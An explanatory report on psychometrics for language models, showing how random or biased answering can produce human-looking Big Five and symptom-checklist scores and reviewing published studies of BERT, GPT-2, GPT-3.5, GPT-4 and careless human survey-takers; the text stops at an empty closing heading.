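# Chance baselines for questionnaire scores: telling a language model's answers from random answering

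## Sum-scores, human norms and the scores that random answering gives

A psychological questionnaire is a list of statements or questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as extraversion, anxiety or moral outlook. They convert a person's answers to numbers, add them up and compare the total with other people's. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given questionnaires to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. A model with only this training is called a base model. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Researchers can give either kind a questionnaire by pasting in a statement with its list of answers and recording which answer comes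 out.

Nearly any way of answering a questionnaire produces a total score. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, point out that an LLM always generates some response, so a researcher can always calculate a mean score for a trait such as psychopathy, whether or not the model has that trait. Rolling a die for every answer also produces a total. Its expected value is easy to calculate, and on many questionnaires it is close to the human average. A model that scores like an ordinary person may therefore resemble that person, or its answers may have nothing to do with the questions.

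### Items, keying and the sum-score

Each statement or question in a questionnaire is an item. Answers often range from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A group of items meant to measure one trait forms a scale, and most personality scales mix items that point in opposite directions. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, an article on how psychologists classify items, gives two examples of self-esteem items: "I feel that I have a number of good qualities" and "I feel I do not have much to be proud of". The first is forward-keyed because agreeing with it should raise the self-esteem score, and the second is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it should lower the score.

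To calculate a sum-score, the researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items and then adds up the answers to all the items. On a five-point scale, a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays the same. With options numbered from 1 to $L$, an answer $x$ becomes $L+1-x$. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, describe the sum-score as an equally weighted sum of the item scores. Some papers report the average per item instead, which carries the same information. For example, a total of 30 on ten items is an average of 3.0.

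Scale authors mix the two kinds of item because of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the answer scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. The best-known kind in people is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing. *Measuring single constructs by single items* (Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues, 2017) describes balanced keying, where half the items run each way, as good practice, but many scales don't have it.

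The scale midpoint is the value halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores. Ten items answered from 1 to 5 can give a sum-score from 10 to 50, so the midpoint is 30.

### Human norms

A total score of 34 can only be interpreted against a standard. Some tests have a built-in standard (a child passes a reading test by reading a text aloud within a set time and with few enough errors), but Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019) note in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* that the vast majority of psychological tests rank a person against a reference population. To do this, the researcher needs a human norm, which consists of the mean score in a large reference sample and a measure of how much people's scores vary around it.

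The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from the mean. A z-score is a score's distance from the norm mean in standard deviations, so on a scale with mean 32 and SD 6, a total of 38 has a z-score of +1. A score's percentile is the percentage of the reference sample that scored at or below it.

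If human scores follow a normal curve, z-scores convert directly into percentiles, so a z-score of 0 is the 50th percentile and +1 is about the 84th. Real scores follow the curve only roughly. Lenhard and colleagues warn that test totals have a limited range and often bunch up at the top or bottom. *Parenting Sense of Competence Scale (PSOC)*, a set of norms for mothers of young infants, gives a small example. Its 5th percentile is about 1.5 SDs below the mean and its 95th about 1.4 SDs above, whereas on a normal curve both would be 1.64 SDs away.

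The choice of reference sample matters more than the shape of the curve. *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs* gives the example of an anxiety item, where a z-score of 0 probably indicates ordinary anxiety if the sample represents the general population, but severe anxiety if the sample consists of patients on a closed psychiatric ward. Norms also only rank a total, on the assumption that the respondent read the questions and answered them. That assumption is fair for most people, but whether it holds for a language model is an open question.

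### What a uniform responder scores

The simplest imaginary respondent who ignores the questions is the uniform responder, who picks each option with equal probability, independently for each item. For an item with options 1 to $L$, the expected answer is the average of the options, $(L+1)/2$, which is 3 for five options.

The variance of one answer is the average of the squared options minus the square of their average:

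$$\frac{(L+1)(2L+1)}{6}-\frac{(L+1)^2}{4}=\frac{L^2-1}{12}.$$

MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, lists the same result. For five options, the distances from the mean of 3 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, as the formula $(25-1)/12$ gives.

Going from one item to a total takes two rules, both of which Widaman and Revelle set out. The mean of a sum is the sum of the item means. The variance of a sum is the sum of the item variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of items, where the covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together. The uniform responder picks each answer independently, so every covariance is zero and the variances simply add. For $k$ items:

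$$\text{mean}=\frac{k(L+1)}{2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{k(L^2-1)}{12}.$$

Reverse-keying changes neither number. Flipping turns 1 into $L$, 2 into $L-1$ and so on, which merely relabels a set of equally likely options, and the flipped answer is again equally likely to be anything from 1 to $L$. A uniform responder therefore has the same distribution of totals on an all-forward scale, a balanced scale or anything in between. (Some questionnaires number their options from 0. Every total then drops by $k$, and the variance stays as it was.)

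A chance baseline is the distribution of scores that a specified random responder would obtain on the same scale with the same scoring. For example, on an invented scale with ten items scored 1 to 5, the uniform responder's total has a mean of 30, a variance of 20 and an SD of 4.47. If a human reference sample has a mean of 32 and an SD of 6, the chance mean has a z-score of $-0.33$. That is near the 37th percentile if human scores are roughly normal, so the score would be unremarkable for a person.

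Individual totals from the uniform responder scatter around 30, but most of them also look unremarkable. About 81% of the possible combinations of ten answers give a total from 26 to 38, which is within one human SD of the human mean. Only about 70% of the people in the reference sample would fall in that band, so on this scale a random total is more likely than a real person's to be "within the normal range". This happens because random totals spread less than human ones. People who are high on a trait tend to score high on many of its items, which moves their totals away from the mean, whereas independent random answers largely cancel each other out.

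### Averaging many reruns

The same questionnaire given twice to a language model can get different answers, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software usually draws at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters; at zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time, or nearly so. Because answers vary, researchers usually give the questionnaire many times and report the average of these reruns.

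The SD of the average over $R$ independent reruns is the SD of a single total divided by $\sqrt{R}$. Over 20 reruns, the uniform responder's SD therefore falls from 4.47 to 1.0. A paper could report its score as 30.0 with a standard error of 1.0, which would look like a careful measurement. With 100 reruns the standard error falls to 0.45, and the two-point gap below the human mean is more than four standard errors. A significance test would then find that the uniform responder scores significantly lower on the trait than people do, even though it answers at random.

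The average settles near 30 because 30 is the long-run average of the process that generated the answers. Rerunning the questionnaire reduces the uncertainty about that average, but it doesn't show whether the answers had anything to do with the items.

A second problem with real models is that their repeated answers to the same item are usually alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability paper, explains that counting many outputs from one prompt as separate observations leaves the estimate unchanged but shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, corrects for this with the design effect from survey sampling, $1+\rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. Ten items over 20 reruns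 give 200 answers. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the design effect is 18.1 and the 200 answers are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. For the uniform responder $\rho$ is zero, so all 200 count in full. The correction therefore gives no protection against a chance score, because it widens the error bars when repeated answers are alike but leaves those for random answers unchanged.

### Responders who always agree, or always stay neutral

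Answering uniformly at random is only one way of ignoring the questions. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026), a study of careless survey-takers, lists several others, including giving the same answer all the way down the page and drifting to the middle option. In this report, a content-free responder is any respondent whose answers do not depend on what the items say. It may answer uniformly at random, always choose the neutral option, always choose the same option, or favour one position.

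One formula covers the expected score of all of them. Let $\mu$ be the responder's average raw answer, before any flipping, let $m$ be the midpoint of the answer scale, and let $f$ be the share of forward-keyed items. A forward-keyed item scores $\mu$ on average. A reverse-keyed item scores $2m-\mu$, the mirror image of $\mu$ on the other side of the midpoint. Weighting the two by their shares gives the expected item score:

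$$f\mu+(1-f)(2m-\mu)=m+(2f-1)(\mu-m).$$

Keying multiplies the response bias, $\mu-m$, by $2f-1$. When all items are forward-keyed, the multiplier is 1 and the full bias enters the score. With balanced keying, the multiplier is 0, so every content-free responder scores at the midpoint, however strong the bias.

Between those two cases, bias can produce almost any score. Suppose seven of the ten invented items are forward-keyed and three are reverse-keyed. Someone who answers "strongly agree" throughout scores 3.8 per item, or 38 in total, one SD above the human mean. With three forward-keyed and seven reverse-keyed items, the same answers give 22, near the 5th percentile. A responder who chooses the last option 40% of the time and each of the other four 15% of the time has an average raw answer of 3.5. On the scale with seven forward-keyed items, this responder's expected total is exactly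 32, the same as the human mean, even though the responder has not read the items.

Three content-free responders that answer in quite different ways can also have the same mean. The figures below, calculated for the invented scale, distinguish them by how much the ten scored answers vary within one administration and how much the total varies between reruns.

| Responder | Expected total, all items forward-keyed | Expected total, balanced keying | SD across the ten scored items, balanced keying | SD of the total across reruns |
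|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral (3) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "strongly agree" (5) | 50 | 30 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | about 1.4 | 4.47 |

Before flipping, the answers in the "strongly agree" row are ten identical fives. After flipping, they are five fives and five ones, the widest spread the scale allows. An analyst who has only the flipped scores might take them for strong and varied opinions, but the raw answers show that the responder answered every item the same way. If a paper reports only an average of 30, readers can't tell these three responders apart, or tell any of them from a person who holds middling views.

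Psychologists have long known about the pull towards the midpoint, and mostly regard it as a benefit. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, a paper on a personality test with fully balanced keying, says the test's scores automatically control for acquiescence, since a bias on the forward-keyed items offsets the same bias on the reverse-keyed ones. This prevents a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a trait, but the habit is then mistaken for an average amount of the trait, at least where the average person scores near the midpoint. Konstabel and colleagues likewise note that indiscriminate agreement leaves a person's content score close to the midpoint. They also doubt that the biases ever cancel completely in people, because people may acquiesce more to some items than to others and because reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which readers may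 handle differently.

Ignoring only some of the items can move a person's total toward the chance baseline. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, constructed example answers for a ten-item scale with four options and five reverse-keyed items. One imaginary person had a true total of 14 and another had 36. They then spoiled half of each person's answers in three ways, by having the person overlook negative wording, get confused by it, or agree regardless of content. The totals of 14 rose to 24 or 25, and the totals of 36 fell to 25 or 26. Random answering on that scale gives a mean total of 25 with an SD of 3.5, so the totals no longer distinguished the two people from each other or from random answering.

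A short equation puts the honest and the content-free answers into one frame. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise, and $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-keyed item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one. The sign $k_j$ is unrelated to $k$, the number of items. A higher trait level raises raw answers to forward-keyed items and lowers them to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction. A content-free responder is one whose answers have no trait term, only $m+b_i$ plus noise. Flipping the reverse-keyed answers then gives the keying formula above.

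### Cronbach's alpha

Since an average can't separate these cases, researchers often add a second number as reassurance. Internal consistency is how far the items of a scale vary together, and the usual measure of it is Cronbach's alpha. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* has a plain description: alpha is high when item scores rise and fall in step across participants, so that whoever is high on one item tends to be high on the rest. For $k$ items with variances $\sigma_j^2$ and a total with variance $\sigma_Y^2$,

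$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\right).$$

If the items vary together, their covariances make the total's variance larger than the sum of the item variances, so the fraction is small and alpha is close to 1. A common rule of thumb treats 0.7 as acceptable and 0.9 as excellent. If respondents choose uniformly at random, the covariances are zero, so the total's variance equals the sum of the item variances, the fraction is 1, and alpha is 0. In actual data, alpha would scatter around zero, or slightly below it when there are few respondents.

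A high alpha therefore rules out independent random answering, but not bias. Suppose respondents have no trait and differ only in how inclined they are to agree, and the bias and the noise in the equation of Meyer and colleagues each have a variance of 1. On ten forward-keyed items their alpha is 0.91, because a respondent who is inclined to agree tends to score high on every item. If half of the items are reverse-keyed, the same respondents get an alpha of $-1.11$. The bias then raises half of the scored answers and lowers the other half, so the total varies less than it would if the items were independent, which makes alpha negative. Interpreting either alpha or the mean therefore requires knowing how the items are keyed.

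A low alpha can also mislead when the "respondents" are reruns of one model. Suppose a model gives the same sensible answer to each item on every rerun, apart from a little independent noise. No rerun scores consistently higher than another across the items, so the covariances between items are zero and alpha comes out near zero, as it does for random answering. (With no noise, the total never varies and the formula divides by zero.) Alpha requires respondents who differ consistently from one another, and Peereboom and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a language model should count as one individual or as a population to sample from. Even among people, a good alpha establishes less than many papers suppose. Widaman and Revelle stress that it can be fairly high for a scale that mixes several distinct traits.

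### When chance resembles the population

The invented scale gave an average-looking chance score because its human mean of 32 is close to the midpoint of 30. If people instead averaged 42 with an SD of 5, the chance mean would be 2.4 SDs below the human mean, under the 1st percentile, and only about 7% of random totals would fall within one SD of the human mean. Uniform random answering would rarely produce a score of 42 on such a scale, but a model that always chose "agree" would score 40, close to the human mean, if all the items were forward-scored.

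So random answering gives a score typical of people only where the human norm is within about one human SD of the midpoint, and an unusual score where people mostly agree with the items or mostly reject them.

Careless respondents in the reference sample also pull the norm towards the midpoint. Ertuna and colleagues found that 126 of 1,112 Turkish students failed an item that told them which option to tick. The effect on a mean is usually small. If a tenth of the invented reference sample, whose mean is 32, had answered at random, the rest would average 32.2.

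Length matters more, and longer scales can make random answering harder to detect. Psychologists generally prefer long scales because they are more reliable, but random totals on a long scale cluster more tightly around the midpoint, relative to the range of possible scores. If the invented scale had 60 items and people still averaged 3.2 per item, with an SD of 0.5 per item, the human mean would be 192 with an SD of 30. The uniform responder's totals would have a mean of 180 with an SD of only 11. About 95% of them would fall within one human SD of the human mean, up from 81% on the ten-item version.

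## Big Five personality inventories: average-looking profiles and the spread of repeated answers

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness is organisation and self-discipline, extraversion is sociability and energy, agreeableness is kindness and trust, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Some questionnaires score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. In a handbook chapter, John (2008) presents the five traits as a common framework for many older ways of describing people.

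Researchers who test language models often use the Big Five Inventory (BFI). It has 44 short statements, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait score is the average of 8, 9 or 10 items.

### Random answers against human norms

A responder that picks each answer uniformly at random from 1 to 5 has an expected score of 3.0 on every BFI trait. One random answer has an SD of 1.41, so a random trait score has an SD of 0.50 with 8 items, 0.47 with 9 and 0.45 with 10. *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain* (Rentfrow, Jokela and Lamb, 2015) reports means and between-person SDs for 386,375 British residents who took the BFI online. The last three columns below are calculated, and the percentiles assume human scores are roughly normal.

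| Trait | Items | Human mean (SD) | Chance SD | Percentile of a score of 3.0 | Random scores within one human SD of the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10 | 3.67 (0.64) | 0.45 | 15th | 46% |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | 3.65 (0.70) | 0.47 | 18th | 55% |
| Extraversion | 8 | 3.24 (0.82) | 0.50 | 38th | 85% |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 3.74 (0.62) | 0.47 | 12th | 36% |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 2.97 (0.81) | 0.50 | 51st | 90% |

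Random answering produces roughly average scores on neuroticism and extraversion. On the other three traits its scores are low, but not extremely low, because people tend to describe themselves as curious, reliable and kind. An average neuroticism score is therefore very weak evidence about a model, and an average agreeableness score is somewhat better evidence. How low a random score looks also depends on the norm used. *Depression, anxiety, and associated factors in patients with diabetes* summarises a large American sample with openness means between 3.79 and 3.96. Compared with those means, a random score of 3.0 falls between about the 7th and the 14th percentile.

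A model that always answers "agree" scores closer to the human average than random answering does on some traits. *Navigating the medical journey*, a study of medical students, lists the scoring key, which reverses only 16 of the 44 items and has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items for every trait. Answering 4 ("agree") throughout gives 3.60 for openness and 3.25 for extraversion, near the 46th and 50th percentiles of the British sample. It also gives 3.11 for both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 3.25 for neuroticism.

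With this keying, a habit of agreeing pushes all five expected scores above 3.0, and a habit of disagreeing pushes them all below it. So no content-free responder can be expected to score high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism.

### BERT and GPT-2 as human percentiles

Some of the first personality tests of language models reported scores as human percentiles. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to BERT and GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019 with no chat training. They rewrote each item as a fill-in-the-blank sentence ("I am {blank} the life of the party") and recorded which of five adverbs, from "never" to "always", had the highest probability in the model's output. They then calculated where the model's scores fell among those of about a million people.

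Each trait has ten items and is scored from 0 to 40. The scoring formulas differ by trait, but all give a uniform responder a mean of 20 and an SD of 4.47. The last column shows where that mean falls in the human distribution, based on the human means and SDs in the paper's appendix.

| Trait | BERT | GPT-2 | Chance mean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 (42nd percentile) | 21 (54th) | 20 (52nd) |
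| Agreeableness | 27 (39th) | 24 (25th) | 20 (14th) |
| Conscientiousness | 25 (54th) | 29 (73rd) | 20 (31st) |
| Emotional stability | 22 (60th) | 25 (71st) | 20 (53rd) |
| Openness | 25 (24th) | 28 (39th) | 20 (8th) |

Caron and Srivastava observed that every score lay within 26 percentile points of the human median. They took this as a sign that the models had to some extent picked up the population's distribution of personality from their training text. But the mean score from random answering also falls within that range on three of the five traits. It falls outside the range on agreeableness and openness, where both models score closer to the human median than the average random respondent does.

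That difference is weaker than it looks, because the score from a single randomly answered questionnaire can easily fall far from 20. Five random scores would stray from 20 by at least as much as BERT's did more than a third of the time, and by at least as much as GPT-2's about one time in ten. These ten scores therefore can neither rule out random answering nor establish it. The adverbs also complicate the results, since a model may simply prefer the more common word, a problem the paper acknowledges.

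The paper's other experiments give better evidence that the models used the content. When Caron and Srivastava put a sentence such as "I am never the life of the party" before the questions, the trait scores tended to move in the direction the sentence implied. The correlation between expected and observed changes was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2, or 0.25 and 0.40 after correcting for the possibility that the models were just copying the adverb. The effect is modest, but answers that didn't depend on content would not move with the sentence at all.

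### Spread within one set of answers

Another set of human averages circulates in this literature: 3.44 for openness, 3.60 for conscientiousness, 3.41 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 2.80 for neuroticism. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) calculated these in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* from 619,150 people's answers to a different, 120-item questionnaire.

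The σ of about 1.0 beside each average is the spread of one person's scored answers across the items of a trait, averaged over everyone. It is not the SD between people, and using it to calculate percentiles makes random answering look more typical than it is. On agreeableness, replacing the British between-person SD of 0.62 with 1.02 would move random answering from the 12th percentile to the 23rd.

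Jiang and colleagues reported σ because, they reasonably argued, an average alone can't establish a personality, and a respondent with a stable trait should answer its items alike once the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. They credited Alpaca and GPT-3.5 with human-level consistency on this measure. Answering uniformly at random gives a σ of about 1.41. Alpaca's values run from 0.87 to 1.08, close to the human ones. GPT-3.5's are 1.76, 1.52, 1.53, 1.22 and 1.69, so its answers were more spread out than random ones on four of the five traits. This doesn't mean its answers were random, since a respondent who favours the extreme options also gets a large σ, but it is hard to call them consistent at a human level.

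BART, a small older model, is an even clearer case in the same table. Its openness score was exactly 3.00, but each of its σ values is the largest possible for the average beside it. This can only happen if every scored answer was a 1 or a 5, which is what choosing one extreme option throughout would produce.

A model can also have a human-like σ while giving nearly the same answer to every item. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave a thousand-item version of the questionnaire to five models without chat training. OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" 93% of the time. Flipping the reverse-keyed items turns those answers into a mixture of 2s and 4s with an SD close to 1.0, and OPT-30B's σ values were between 0.99 and 1.23, compared with 0.98 to 1.13 for people. Average scores can look human for the same reason. GPT-NeoX-20B chose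 "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of items and still scored 3.38 on openness and 3.23 on extraversion, close to the human averages of 3.44 and 3.41.

Song and colleagues then deleted only the statement from the question, and the models still favored the same option. With the option letters removed, four of the five models chose "Very Accurate" for every item. Those four therefore got the same scores as one another on all five traits, which depended only on the share of forward-keyed items in the questionnaire.

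The early papers relied on two tests, a human-like average and a human-like spread, and models whose answers didn't depend on the questions passed both. Those models are now obsolete, and chat models answer quite differently.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini in 2,500 settings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, tested whether a chat model's BFI scores stay stable when the questionnaire is presented differently. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders, giving 2,500 settings. In each setting they also shuffled the items and set the temperature to zero. The SD below is the standard deviation of a trait score across these settings.

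| Trait | Human SD used in the study | Chance SD (calculated) | GPT-3.5-Turbo mean (SD) | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini-1.0-Pro | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.7 | 0.45 | 4.31 (0.44) | 3.77 (0.87) | 4.15 (0.53) | 3.94 (0.75) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.7 | 0.47 | 4.15 (0.39) | 4.50 (0.80) | 4.08 (0.48) | 4.19 (0.67) |
| Extraversion | 0.9 | 0.50 | 3.89 (0.43) | 3.58 (0.82) | 3.55 (0.52) | 3.15 (0.78) |
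| Agreeableness | 0.7 | 0.47 | 4.13 (0.38) | 4.30 (0.81) | 4.22 (0.46) | 4.07 (0.65) |
| Neuroticism | 0.8 | 0.50 | 2.35 (0.42) | 1.48 (0.72) | 2.36 (0.52) | 2.13 (0.73) |

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's standard deviations were significantly smaller than the human ones on all five traits, and concluded that the model was not answering at random. This doesn't follow, because answers chosen uniformly at random would also have smaller standard deviations than the human ones on every trait. The study's test statistic, the human variance divided by the model's, ranged from 2.7 to 5.4 for GPT-3.5. For random answers it would range from about 2.2 to 3.2, which would also be highly significant with 2,500 settings.

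The spread should instead be compared with the chance SD, which makes the models look much less consistent. GPT-3.5's scores vary slightly less than random answering on four traits and about as much on openness. Gemini's vary about as much as chance. GPT-4's and LLaMA's vary more than chance on every trait, so if a small spread were a sign of meaningful answers, both models would look worse than random answering.

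The conclusion that the answers aren't random is correct, but the evidence for it is in the means, not the SDs. A random responder's average over 2,500 settings would be within a few hundredths of 3.0, and GPT-4's average for conscientiousness is 4.50. Bias can't explain that figure either, since even a model that answered "strongly agree" to everything would score only 3.22. All four models also average above 3.0 on four traits and below it on neuroticism, a pattern that a model ignoring the items' content couldn't produce because of how the items are keyed.

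GPT-4's large spread may come partly from a few settings where the model read the scale backwards. Huang and colleagues classed 5.6% of GPT-4's results as outliers. For GPT-3.5, nearly all the outliers came from settings in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options in descending order, and they suspected that the model had trouble interpreting the options there. Suppose a model scores 4.7 on conscientiousness in most settings and the mirror image, 1.3, in 5.6% of them. Its mean would be 4.51 and its SD 0.78, nearly GPT-4's figures. (The same story doesn't fit GPT-4's openness score, so it can't be the whole explanation.)

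The study also repeated the BFI on GPT-3.5 every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found almost no significant change in the averages. A uniform responder's averages would also have held steady. The spread of the scores is better evidence against random answering, because the SDs ran from 0.17 to 0.28, well under the chance values of 0.45 to 0.50.

GPT-3.5's scores also change with instructions, which further supports the case for real tendencies. It averaged 3.89 on extraversion by default, 2.19 when told to answer as a person with reserved and lower energy levels, and 4.10 when told to be full of energy and positive emotions. *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, used role assignments together with tests of truthfulness and safety to argue that the scores are valid. Models given negative roles produced more toxic and misleading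 answers on those tests.

This shows that an instruction can change both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour. It doesn't show that a model's default score predicts its behaviour, and Huang and colleagues concede in the reliability paper that a model may answer a scale consistently but behave inconsistently. Socially desirable answering would also produce a low score on neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits.

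### How much single answers move

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) later drew a more pessimistic conclusion about stability in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave the BFI and a 27-item test of darker traits to open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They asked the questions one at a time within a single conversation and reshuffled the order 250 times. In their first version, they reported that even models above 400 billion parameters had SDs above 0.4 on the five-point scale, and that reordering alone shifted measurements by 20% of the scale on average. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they lowered the first figure to 0.3 and replaced the second with a statement that reordering can cause large shifts.

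An SD of 0.3 here describes the answers to one question across the 250 runs, whereas the similar figures for GPT-3.5 above are Huang and colleagues' measurements of the spread of a whole trait score. It is about a fifth of the chance SD for a single question, which is 1.41. A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have an SD of 0.3. If answers to different questions varied independently, a nine-item trait score would have an SD of only 0.1, against 0.47 for random answers. The trait score's SD would be larger if a new order pushed many answers in the same direction.

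So the large models were far from random. Tosato and colleagues judge their "instability" against the needs of medical, legal and educational uses, where an answer that depends on the order of the questions could do harm. Their human figures describe differences between people, not how much one person's answers would change over 250 reshuffled questionnaires, so we can't tell from the study how much less stable the models are than a person.

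Some of the remedies increased the variation in answers. Models that reasoned step by step before answering generally varied more from run to run, apparently because they arrived at different justifications each time. Those experiments used a temperature of 0.6 for both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions. In models above 50 billion parameters, rewording the questions increased the variation compared with reordering alone. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation reduced the variation in these larger models but increased it in smaller ones.

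Steadiness has the same weakness as the other measures of spread, since a model that answered "agree" to everything would have a question-level SD of zero. The pattern of the scores is again evidence against such uniform answering here. As models grew, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose and neuroticism fell, until the scores were outside the range typical of people. Tosato and colleagues warn that these extreme scores may account for some of the steadiness, because an answer already at the end of the scale has little room to move.

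## Dark-trait scales and symptom checklists: when random answers look like a disorder

People score near or somewhat above the midpoint on most Big Five traits, so random answers produce a fairly ordinary profile. Other questionnaires ask about panic, despair or cruelty, which most people report rarely or never, so the average person scores near the bottom. Random answers still score in the middle, which on a symptom scale usually counts as a sign of a disorder.

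### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 lists seven of anxiety. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") through 1 ("several days") and 2 ("more than half the days") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total of 10 is a common cutoff for a probable disorder on either checklist. *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms*, a study of 411 online workers, used this cutoff for both.

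A uniform responder averages 1.5 per symptom, with a variance of $(4^2-1)/12=1.25$. All figures below are calculated, and the percentages come from counting every possible combination of answers.

| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Chance mean (SD) | 13.5 (3.35) | 10.5 (2.96) |
| Random totals of 10 or more | 88% | 63% |
| Random totals below 5 | 0.3% | 2% |
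| Always "several days" | 9 | 7 |
| Always "more than half the days" | 18 | 14 |

Most random respondents therefore screen positive for depression, and almost none look healthy. Neither checklist has reverse-keyed items, so nothing cancels out a bias toward one end of the response scale. Someone who ticks "not at all" or "nearly every day" throughout, without reading, will look perfectly healthy or severely ill, respectively. Some long clinical inventories include validity scales to catch random answering, but these two checklists have none.

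In a national American health survey from 2009 to 2014, most people's PHQ-9 scores were bunched at the low end, with a long tail of high scores. The skewness, a measure of asymmetry, was between 1.8 and 2.2, depending on age group. The uniform responder's totals are symmetrical, so their skewness is zero.

### Careless answering in people

Survey researchers ran into this problem before anyone gave the checklists to a language model. *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)* (Agley, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Every group filled in the same checklists, but the groups faced different checks beforehand, and one group faced none. Under the strictest checks, workers had to say which number they would dial in an emergency, what an eggplant is called and whether they had done business in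 Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics. They also had to answer two questions that only a careful reader would get right.

The final sample had 1,119 people. Without checks, the mean PHQ-9 score was 10.2, which counts as moderate depression. With the strict checks it was 7.1, which counts as mild. The GAD-7 mean was 8.6 without checks and 6.2 with them.

The strict version rejected 210 workers as careless (about 43%) and passed 277. If the unchecked group had the same share of careless workers, and everyone else in it scored like those who passed, then its careless workers must have averaged about 14.4 on the PHQ-9 and 11.6 on the GAD-7 (calculated), each about one point above the chance mean.

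But these workers probably weren't choosing each answer independently. To produce the spread Agley and colleagues report, the workers' totals would need SDs of about 7 and 5.5, roughly twice the chance values. That would happen if some workers gave mostly high answers and others mostly low ones. Cronbach's alpha for the PHQ-9 also fits this explanation. It was 0.94 in the unchecked group, the highest of the four groups, whereas independent random answers would have lowered it. Agley and colleagues suggest that careless workers may favour the high end of the scale, but also note that more depressed people may be more likely to answer carelessly.

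Other studies have found similar results. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, 1,708 of 6,832 online workers (25%) said they had an illness the researchers made up. Those workers also reported more real illnesses and worse health, and they answered less consistently. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health*, a commentary on such studies, lists anxiety, depression, mania, worry and loss of pleasure as symptoms on which careless respondents scored higher.

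Random answering can greatly inflate the apparent rate of an illness. If 5% of attentive people reach the PHQ-9 cutoff and a tenth of the sample answers at random, about 13% of the whole sample would reach the cutoff, and most of those people would have answered at random.

Careless answering can also create false correlations. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, tested 779 people online on symptom surveys and one of two cognitive tasks. People who answer carelessly score high on symptoms and tend to do badly on tasks, so symptoms and poor performance appear related. When the researchers removed people whose survey answers looked careless, the false correlations disappeared. A bigger sample makes a false correlation more likely to reach statistical significance.

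These surveys include attentive respondents as well as careless ones. But if a language model's answers don't depend on what the questions say, every rerun is like a careless respondent's answers, and there may be no attentive group to compare them with.

### "Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?"

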